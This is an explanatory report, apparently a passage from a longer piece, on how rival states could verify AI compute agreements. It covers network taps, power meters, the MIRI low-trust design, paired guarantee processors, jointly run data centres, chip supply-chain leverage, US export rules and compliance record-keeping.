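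Harack and colleagues estimate that states could design, build and install such equipment after as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside AI chips would take several years. Factories with older processes could make the monitoring equipment while engineers from both sides watched. Baker and colleagues add that the equipment's designers could put security first, whereas AI chip companies are under pressure to favour speed and early release. However, specialised security hardware has failed before, as when a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020.

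### Taps, sensors and enclosures

Most proposals combine network taps, sealed enclosures and analog sensors that measure physical quantities such as power draw or temperature. An enclosure surrounds a server or a group of servers so that nobody can reach the chips or add a cable unnoticed. This supports the taps and sensors. For example, a tap is useless if data can go around it.

A meter that takes a thousand readings a second needs only a very slow processor. A tap has to keep up with its cable, but it only copies and hashes the data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends taps with fixed circuits and no software, which leaves an attacker no program to exploit. These taps would read the addressing information on each packet of data but never interpret its contents. Cankaya and colleagues say that a link at the edge of a data centre typically carries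 100 gigabits per second. Huang expects an inspectable security device to handle 10 gigabits per second, so about ten such devices would have to share the link.

### How much data a tap has to handle

The amount of data depends on where the tap goes. The figures for chips and servers below come from Baker and colleagues. The last row assumes a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. It uses Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case figures of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second per GPU and about 200 bytes of packaging per token.

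| Position of the tap | Data per second | Time to fill a 1-terabyte drive |
|---|---|---|
| One AI chip's links to memory and other chips | Terabytes | 1 second or less |
| One server's links to other servers | About 100 gigabytes | 10 seconds |
| All text leaving the data centre | About 80 gigabytes | 12.5 seconds |

A tap at chip level would capture the most data, but the links there are proprietary and the memory sits in the same package as the chip. Fitting a tap would require redesigning that equipment, which would again involve the manufacturer. Server links use more open standards and separate parts, but a tap that stored all their traffic would fill 8,640 drives a day for each server. Storing a random ten-thousandth of the data would fill less than one drive a day. A tap on server links would also miss anything that chips exchange inside the server, and it could not read encrypted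 traffic unless the Prover shared the keys under controlled conditions.

All the text leaving the data centre amounts to less data than one server exchanges with its neighbours, so a tap at the edge is much more practical than one between servers. Text is also easier to interpret than the arrays of numbers that chips send each other. But the tap only records what leaves the data centre, and the Prover could still run a forbidden job inside, so the Verifier also needs some measure of how much work the chips are doing.

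### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter seems a natural way to measure that work. The total energy a machine uses is

*E* = *aD* + *bH* + *O*,

where *D* is the number of declared operations, *H* the number of hidden ones, *a* and *b* the energy each kind takes, and *O* the overhead, such as idle power. The Verifier can read *E* from the meter and *D* from the Prover's declaration. It does not know *a*, *b* or *O* exactly, and all three depend partly on choices the Prover makes. If the declared work used less energy than the Verifier has to allow for, the Prover can spend the difference on hidden work.

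*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these quantities on NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could do in the same period. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A real cheat might not reach this upper limit, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 on the same scale. When the Verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions, with other restrictions on the Prover, the limit fell to 0.059.

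If those results scaled up, a Prover with 10,000 chips could hide the full output of at least 4,100 of them from a Verifier that had only power meters, but no more than 590 under the strictest conditions. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the Prover did the declared work, which the Verifier would have to confirm another way. Power meters are therefore useful mainly when combined with records that the Verifier can test.

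Baker and colleagues expect all monitoring from outside the chip to leave a margin of error. The margin will matter more over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Reducing the margin might take a sensor for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### Following one request through the MIRI design

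*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It describes how taps and re-running could work together. Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre:

1. **The tap records the traffic.** The question and the answer pass through a cable with one of the Verifier's taps on it. The tap sees only a stream of bytes, mixed with everything else on the cable. It calculates a hash of each group of packets and signs it.
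2. **The Verifier receives the signed hashes and nothing else.** The Prover gets an identical copy and recalculates the hashes from its own recording, to confirm that the tap sent out no other information. It keeps the original data, with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
3. **The Verifier picks some hashes at random.** This may happen much later. It sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated room inside the Prover's data centre, and the Prover has to supply the matching data. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the Prover has failed the check.
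4. **Computers in the room re-run the work.** They reconstruct the question, give it to the declared model and see whether the same answer comes out. They also check the job against the agreed rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
5. **The room releases a short result.** If there is no problem, this may be just the list of hashes that the computers checked.

As with cut and choose, the Prover commits to its records before it knows which ones the Verifier will pick. The Verifier can also check old records later with better software, as long as the Prover still has the data.

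A wrong answer in step 4 could mean that the Prover cheated or that a stray particle flipped a bit, and the Verifier can't tell which from the answer alone. The agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every fault as a violation, but excusing them all would let a cheating Prover pass off violations as malfunctions. The MIRI draft says the parties should test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate a fault, but it leaves the details of the investigation open.

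### How each side relies on its own chips

The MIRI draft claims that no digital chip in this system has to be trusted by both sides. The argument depends on the two sides fearing different things, a false report for the Verifier and a leak for the Prover.

The Verifier can trust the hashes because it supplies the tap. The Prover does not trust the tap, so it passes the tap's output through its own forwarding device. This device reads the incoming light signal and sends a new one on its own schedule, which removes any message hidden in the timing or other properties of the light. The forwarding device might alter the hashes, so a glass splitter sends a copy of its output back to the Verifier's equipment, which compares it with what the tap sent.

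The isolated room has at least three computers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. They come from different supply chains, and no result leaves the room unless they agree. A computer simple enough to trust would be too slow to run a large AI model, so it passes the question to a fast AI chip that nobody has to trust. It does not send that chip the Prover's claimed answer, so a rigged chip cannot copy the answer and would normally have to run the model.

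Both sides do have to trust the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures. The simplest splitter consists of optical fibres with their glass cores fused together. Either side could ask for one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

The claim is plausible, but each side still needs some chips it trusts. The MIRI draft advises a party to distrust any chip not made in its own country, so a state without chip factories would have to rely on an ally. The isolated room also puts the Prover at greater risk than the taps do, because the Verifier's own computer handles the Prover's models and customer data there.

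Nobody has yet tested the whole system in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of their gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have built equipment that does a similar job at full speed, but it is for an owner who trusts it. Cankaya's group expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

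### Processors and enclosures from rival blocs

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose placing the monitoring much closer to the AI chip. Each chip would share a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which checks that the chip's work follows agreed rules. If two blocs of countries could not agree on one processor, each could design and make its own to the same specification. All the data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would achieve nothing unless the other had a matching one.

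The mechanism that compares the outputs still needs an enclosure that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They expect the duplication to raise the cost of the security equipment from, say, 5 per cent of the AI chip's cost to 10 per cent.

Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. That does not work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc that made its rival's processors might add a way to restrict the rival's chips. The paired processors have a similar weakness, because if one bloc's processor deliberately gave a wrong output, the device would lock and the chip would stop working. In the MIRI design, a disagreement in the isolated room only holds back a report, and the data centre can keep serving customers.

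The blocs would also have to oversee production together. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000 thoroughly. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the tested sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, and the chance of testing that one would be 0.1 per cent.

### A data centre that both sides guard

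The parties could also run the checks in a separate data centre that they build, maintain and secure together. Harack and colleagues describe it as a neutral place where computers test secret data that neither side can read. Hashes from the monitored data centres prove that the Prover has brought the right data. The site can be small because it handles only a sample of the work.

Baker and colleagues describe a way for two rivals to divide control of such a site. The Verifier supplies, guards and runs the computers. The Prover controls the space around them, including every cable and person that leaves. This lets the Verifier rely on the result while the Prover limits what gets out.

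A single site is easier to guard than an isolated room in every data centre, but the Prover has to send its secrets there and may refuse to, even if the data is encrypted on the way. The parties also have to agree on a location, and the host might gain an advantage if the agreement broke down. Harack and colleagues say that a realistic plan for such a site still has to be developed.

All three designs leave something for the rivals to create together:

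| Design | What each side can supply alone | What they must build or approve together |
|---|---|---|
| Taps and an isolated room | Its own taps, forwarding devices and checking computers | Optical parts, enclosures, data formats and the physical security of every site |
| Paired processors from rival blocs | Its own processor, and perhaps one layer of the enclosure | The specification, the comparison mechanism, the complete enclosure and oversight of production |
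| A mutually verified data centre | Guards, inspectors and secret tests | The whole site, and a way to bring data in safely |

The MIRI design seems to require the least joint engineering, because the two sides do not have to build a chip together and the optical parts they share are simple. But both sides have to keep watching every site.

### Can the computers repeat the work exactly?

The check in step 4 works best if the same question always produces exactly the same answer. AI chips do not guarantee this because they round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many customers' requests the chip is processing at once. Over a long calculation, a tiny difference may change a word in the answer.

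If the Verifier tolerates small differences, a Prover can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs at full load could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way, even with good statistical checks. At that rate, a Prover could leak a trillion-byte model in under three days. This is by far the largest of the leaks they expect to remain in their gateway.

Exact repetition would close that gap, and it may not burden the Prover much. According to the MIRI draft, the Prover has to record its hardware type, model, software versions, how it divides work among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding exactly in software for a model with four billion parameters, though the program is not built for speed. Cankaya and colleagues also point to software from the Chinese developer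 DeepSeek that makes a leading model's output repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

The checking computers may account for more of the cost. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip on other hardware costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chip, which would be practical only at very small scales. But the Verifier can keep the scale small by checking a random sample of requests. In an example from the MIRI draft, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day. If 11,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the Verifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of the requests broke the rules. The checks cover about one request in 1.5 million, so even at 10,000 times the normal cost, they would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of the computing.

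Some methods may not need exact repetition or the isolated room. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output. The better the prediction, the less hidden data the output can carry. The MIRI draft offers zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback. With these cryptographic proofs, the Prover could show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. With current methods, one proof for a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 13 minutes on one GPU, so 100 GPUs could produce nearly 11,000 a day. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and cannot yet reproduce an AI chip's rounding.

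Training a model is harder to check than using it to answer questions. The chips in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, so the Verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or put taps on its fastest links. Baker and colleagues describe re-running random segments of the training, but researchers have done only limited experiments on whether this would catch false records.

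### Guards who can never leave

The MIRI draft assumes that the parties continuously monitor who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch, the cables on the taps and the outer perimeter. Sensors also monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds. Seals alone would not be enough, partly because a state can secretly practise its attack on a copy of the equipment.

Cankaya and colleagues aim to keep hidden channels below about a kilobit per second, which they consider much more achievable than eliminating them. At that speed, sending out a trillion-byte model would take more than 250 years, but a hidden job could still send out a short, valuable result within a minute. They therefore say that the Verifier also needs to check how much work the chips are doing, for example with taps inside the data centre. Power meters alone are too imprecise for that.

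Guarding is also much more expensive per chip at small sites. The draft sets a target for the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, 1 per cent is $3 million. For 16 H100s, the threshold in the draft treaty described earlier, it is $4,800, but staffing a single guard post around the clock takes at least four full-time people. Owners would probably have to move their chips to a few large sites. If states still did not trust the monitoring, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests switching the chips off as a last resort, as the draft treaty would require.

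### Chips that nobody enrolled

Like inspections of declared sites, this equipment cannot find chips in undeclared buildings. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem out of their design. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could secretly make powerful chips without guarantee processors, or stockpile ordinary chips, and they want an international body to register chips that lack these processors. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction. They also suggest servers that keep their operating licence only while the owner complies, though existing chips would first have to be installed in them.

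If the rule is a global limit on training, nearly all frontier AI chips have to be enrolled, because a small fraction of them is enough for a secret training run. Shavit's example of such a run uses 3,800 H100s, less than 0.02 per cent of the estimated world stock of these chips.

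## What this means for chip supply chains and compliance

Parties that want to enrol nearly every AI chip in a verification scheme need the consent of the chips' owners. Some methods also require cooperation from the companies that designed and made the chips, and those companies may be in countries that have not signed any agreement.

### Who has to agree

| Method | Who must agree | Who need not be involved |
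|---|---|---|
| Inspecting equipment as it stands | The data-centre owner | The chip's designer and factory |
| Taking apart a sample | The chips' owner, and the designer if inspectors need the layout | The factory |
| Putting monitors around the chips | The data-centre owner and the monitors' makers | The AI chip's designer and factory |
| Adding a feature by firmware | The designer, who signs the firmware, and the owner, who installs it | The factory |
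| Making a new chip jointly | The designer and its suppliers, the factory, the memory and packaging companies, and their governments | Nobody in the supply chain |

Direct inspection could cover most of the world's AI computing power if five companies consented. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025. All five are American, so a single government could require them to admit inspectors. The other 29 per cent is spread among many more owners, and a Verifier looking for secret training would probably worry more about them.

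However, the owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. In guidance for an earlier licensing scheme, BIS recognised that one company may own the building, another guard it, a third own the chips, a fourth handle digital security and a fifth use the computing power. An inspector might have the chip owner's permission to open a server and still face objections from the company running its model on it.

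Joint manufacture requires the most parties to agree. For a GPU like NVIDIA's Rubin, it would need the cooperation of NVIDIA, the companies that license circuit blocks to it, TSMC, and at least one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. The memory maker is included because each stack of memory sits on its own control chip, where a Trojan could copy the AI model as it passes through. The governments of the United States, Taiwan and probably South Korea would also have to approve. A refusal from TSMC would end the project, whereas inspectors refused by one data-centre owner can still visit the others.

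### A few companies with a lot of leverage

NVIDIA's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so a feature that NVIDIA added could affect most new capacity. It would not affect Google's chips, which Broadcom supplies. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as two million H100s (Epoch AI's *AI chips*).

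TSMC has wider reach because it manufactures AI chips for NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD. If it agreed to make only chips with a required feature, nearly every leading-edge AI chip designed outside China would have it. ASML has leverage even earlier in the supply chain because nobody can equip a new leading-edge factory without its machines, but it cannot control what a customer prints with a machine it has already sold.

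The United States already relies on factories to check advanced chips. In January 2025, BIS set out due-diligence procedures for foundries and packaging companies that handle these chips, which must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre products unless they can show otherwise. A rule issued in November 2026 narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved or authorised list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

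This checks customers and paperwork, and it would not reveal a Trojan. But a factory records how many wafers it has processed and where it sent the chips. With those records, a registry could start from a complete count instead of searching for chips after their sale.

Depending on so few companies is also risky. If someone stole NVIDIA's firmware-signing key, the reports from most of the world's AI chips would become doubtful at once. An earthquake or blockade in Taiwan could stop deliveries of verified chips, which would put governments under pressure to accept unverified ones.

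A government can also lose leverage by using it. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold about 362,000 H20s, its chip for the Chinese market, in the first quarter of 2025 and 17,000 in the third. Between those quarters, Washington imposed a licence requirement and Beijing questioned whether the chip was safe. Huawei kept selling about 200,000 AI chips a quarter. A buyer that switches to Huawei no longer depends on NVIDIA for firmware, so NVIDIA can no longer add anything to that buyer's chips.

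### How long a new feature takes

As a rough guide, a designer can release new firmware in one or two months. Adding a small controller to a circuit board may take several months if the parts are available. Changing the die takes more than two years, because engineers have to fit the new circuit into the chip's design, test it and have it manufactured.

Rubin is already entering data centres, so a new circuit would have to wait for a later chip. NVIDIA plans to release the next generation, Feynman, in 2028. A feature that the parties agreed on in January 2027 would probably be too late for Feynman unless NVIDIA had already left room for it in the design. Joint design with a rival state would also take longer than an ordinary change. The first AI models trained on the new chips would come later still, as about a year passed between the release of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and the first models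 trained on them.

Companies keep installing chips without the feature. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 the largest sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million.

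The total may be too high, because the list of sites includes some still under construction. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at the same rate from 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have reached only about 32 million by July. A reasonable range is therefore 30 to 45 million, and none of that computing power is in chips that rivals built together.

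Suppose the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and the first chips with the new feature arrive in January 2029. By then the world would have 300 to 450 million H100-equivalents without it. If every chip sold from that date had the feature and nobody retired an old one, the share without it would fall as follows:

| Time after first delivery | Share without the feature if growth continues | Share without the feature if yearly sales stop growing |
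|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 2 years | 16 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 3 years | 6 per cent | 36 per cent |

The first column of percentages may be too optimistic. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year, and Epoch AI doubts that frontier developers can keep expanding at their current pace without an economic transformation. Slower growth would leave fewer old chips to deal with in 2029, but those chips would make up a large share of the total for longer.

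Even 6 per cent could be far too much, because the old chips would still work and Shavit's example of a secret training run needs only 3,800 H100s. A treaty therefore cannot rely on the old chips' share shrinking as new ones are added. Owners would have to scrap the old chips, switch them off or put monitors around them.

Scrapping and replacing the oldest chips would be fairly cheap. NVIDIA sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, which together have the computing power of about 280,000 H100s. About 112,000 of the newer B200s could match that. At Epoch AI's figure of $37,000 each, they would cost around $4 billion, less than half a per cent of a year's spending on AI infrastructure. But replacing the whole stock of chips would take about nine months of total factory output, even if output kept growing at its recent rate.

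### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes an Epoch AI figure of about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, which excludes smuggled chips and chips Chinese companies use abroad. Another estimate, based on customs and production data, is that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. The estimates differ partly because foreign companies may own chips in China and Chinese companies may own chips elsewhere.

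Huawei sold about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. Together they had the computing power of roughly 530,000 H100s, or about 4 per cent of the total added worldwide that year. This share could grow. Bernstein Research expects Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba to spend $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments in 2026, according to *Weekly*.

American companies and officials have almost no control over Huawei's Ascend chips. NVIDIA cannot sign firmware for them, and BIS has no export filings that show where Huawei delivered them. The United States can restrict the machines and memory that Chinese factories buy abroad, which may reduce the number of chips made but doesn't help anyone verify existing ones. Adding a feature would require Huawei's consent, and joint manufacture would also require the consent of the Chinese factory and the Chinese government.

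An American inspector would have the same reason to distrust Huawei's keys as a Chinese inspector has to distrust NVIDIA's. She could still count Ascends, open servers and trace cables if the owner let her in. A laboratory can learn some things without the owner's help. In 2024 the analysis company TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. Showing that the die had no backdoor would be much harder than identifying its maker, since the only layout to compare it with would come from Huawei or its partners.

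The total number of chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that 125,000 to 175,000 of the newer Ascend 910C were sold each quarter in 2025, and warns against taking the range too literally. That range spans 50,000 chips, but about 5,000 would match the 3,800 H100s in Shavit's example. If China declared 150,000 for a quarter, estimates from sales data could not show whether it had left out enough for a secret training run. A Verifier would need the factory's own records and a way to check them against the wafers and packaging materials the factory used.

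### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues rated six examples of international agreements, first as if states implemented them today and then as if states did so after five years of serious effort. They did not list the hardware for each agreement in the same place, so the last column is inferred from the methods they describe.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? | Hardware it needs |
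|---|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits | None in particular |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits | Chips that inspectors can identify and count |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes | A shared site that members can inspect |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe | Monitors that work continuously and report quickly |
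| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes | Monitors around existing chips, and a data centre that both sides verify |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited | Trusted parts inside each weapon, or access to open it |

The "political limits" in the first two rows concern misuse. A state that sends 10,000 chips abroad can have inspectors confirm that they arrived, but has to accept some risk that the recipient will use them against it. Harack and colleagues expect privacy-preserving digital checks to reduce this risk only slightly.

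Regulating data centres improves the most, from "no" to "yes", and does not depend on jointly made AI chips. Most of the work could therefore go ahead without NVIDIA opening its designs or TSMC admitting foreign engineers. This also helps with Huawei's chips, since monitors around a chip need not rely on its designer. But someone has to build the monitors and the shared data centre, and the five years do not start until governments pay for that work.

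Emergency detection is rated only a "maybe", although it would use similar equipment. Speed is one likely difficulty, because a random check weeks later can still expose a violation of a training limit but would be too late to stop an emergency.

Weapons get the worst ratings because they move and because armies keep the way they work secret. A guard can watch a data centre's doors and cables for years, but cannot stay with every drone. Inspectors would have to rely on the parts inside the weapon, so building those parts in cooperation with the manufacturer may matter more for weapons than for data centres.

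These ratings are expert judgements, and nobody has tested a complete system for data centres. To avoid being too optimistic, Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do. If either assumption proves too pessimistic, verification should be easier than they expect.

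### Why a chip's location is not enough

A company can rent a chip over the internet and use it without moving it. For years American export controls did not cover such rentals. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing power was not an export under its rules. Since 2023 a Chinese-owned company has needed a licence to receive an advanced AI chip even outside China, as Greenberg Traurig explains, but it could still rent the same chip from another company.

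The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s.

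Suppose a Malaysian company rents out 1,000 H100s in Johor, just across the water from Singapore. A server in Singapore sends each chip a challenge and gets a valid reply within a millisecond or two, which clearly shows that the chips are where they should be. The limit on remote access applies if the tenant is a subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen but not if it is a Malaysian bank, and the replies would be the same in either case.

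The checks proposed in the Chip Security Act and offered by NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence therefore cannot settle whether the company needs a licence. Examining a chip cannot show who owns the tenant, so an official has to look at rental contracts, payments and company registers, and trace the tenant's ownership up to its ultimate parent. Hardware could help with the other part of the question by recording how many chips each customer used and for how long.

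The chips' user can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that the AI company xAI had built for its own use and that has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s (Epoch AI). The chips stayed in place and their location records remained correct. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule does cover later changes of use, even if whoever has the chips by then took no part in the original sale.

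It also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which share work over a network. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to the same Chinese group would exceed the threshold together, though neither would alone, so an inspector who visited only one might find nothing wrong.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is American-owned. In the Johor example, the company would now need an export licence for new chips, whoever the tenant was.

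### One declaration, three kinds of chip

Suppose a state declares 100,000 AI chips under a treaty with a rival. It has 40,000 imported A100s designed by the rival's companies, 40,000 domestically made chips that perform like Huawei's Ascend 910C, and 20,000 new chips that are as fast as NVIDIA's B200 and have a jointly built security block. All 100,000 chips are in servers of eight.

At Epoch AI's prices, the chips are worth about $2 billion:

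| | Imported and old | Made at home | New, with joint features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Price of each | $12,000 | $20,000 | $37,000 |
| Computing power in H100s | 12,600 | 30,700 | 50,500 |
| What inspectors can certify | Presence, identity, outside wiring and minimum speed | Presence, identity, outside wiring and minimum speed | The same, plus the approved firmware, a signed activity log and approximate location |
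| Who certifies it | The rival's inspectors, with the designer's sales records | The rival's inspectors, with the home factory's records | Engineers from both states |
| What remains uncertain | Past and present use | Use, hidden functions and whether the factory made more | Hidden functions outside the security block |
| Cost of destroying 300 as a sample | $3.6 million | $6 million | $11 million |

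An ordinary inspection costs very little by comparison. A pair of inspectors can open about 32 servers a day, so inspecting all 12,500 once would take one pair around 390 days, or 20 pairs four weeks at five days a week. At $1,000 per inspector per day, the inspection would cost about $800,000, or 0.04 per cent of the chips' value.

The rival could learn the most from destructively examining a sample of the imported chips, because its own companies can supply the layouts. If 1 per cent of the imported chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would probably include at least one altered chip. The declaring state may fear that the designer planted something in the chips before the sale, so it would want its own engineers to examine a sample too.

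The rival would learn less from the same number of home-made chips, because it could compare them only with the home designer's layout. Treating these chips as untrusted would be safer. Monitors around the two older groups would cost $13 million to $128 million if they met the MIRI draft's target of 1 to 10 per cent of the hardware's value.

The new group's features might add between $37 million and $74 million in costs, based on Aarne and Petrie's rough estimate that security equipment adds 5 to 10 per cent to a chip's cost. That estimate covers a separate guarantee processor and leaves out the years of negotiation and the permanent factory inspectors. Nobody has built a chip this way, so the cost could be much higher.

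The new chips are a fifth of the total but have more than half of the computing power. Monitoring them alone would leave out the other 80,000 chips, which together match about 43,000 H100s, more than eleven times as many as Shavit's secret run needs.

### What a compliance officer keeps on file

Current American export rules give some idea of the paperwork. A January 2026 rule made it easier to export chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China, with conditions. According to BIS, an independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the chips can do what the licence application says. The buyer has to screen its customers, and the applicant has to list remote users from China and several other countries. The exporter has to show that the total computing power it sends abroad under the rule stays below half of what it ships to American customers for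 domestic use (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

The laboratory test checks the chips directly, though it cannot rule out hidden circuits. The other conditions depend on documents.

For the 100,000 chips in the example, a compliance officer would need a common set of records for every chip. These would include its serial number, position, photographs of its seal, and each repair or move. She would also keep the name of each customer, the customer's ultimate parent, the rental contract and the amount of computing power used. The rest would depend on the group:

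- For the imported chips, she would keep the export licence, the invoices from each sale and resale, and any laboratory test of the shipment.
- For the home-made chips, she would keep the factory's production and delivery records, including chips that failed testing. Otherwise someone could write off a working chip as scrap and use it elsewhere.
- For the new chips, she would keep the register of public keys, the hashes of approved firmware, and the signed logs and location replies. She would also need the joint inspection reports and a list of cancelled keys.
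- For chips that a laboratory destroyed, she would keep the random draw that selected them, the transport records and the images.

Inspectors would then compare a random sample of the file with the equipment, because even a complete file can be false. This comparison matters most for the two older groups, because their chips produce no signed record that both sides trust.

American export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. That may be too short for a treaty, because a chip can stay in use for longer and a Verifier may want to trace it back to the factory. The officer should keep each chip's records until inspectors have seen the chip destroyed.
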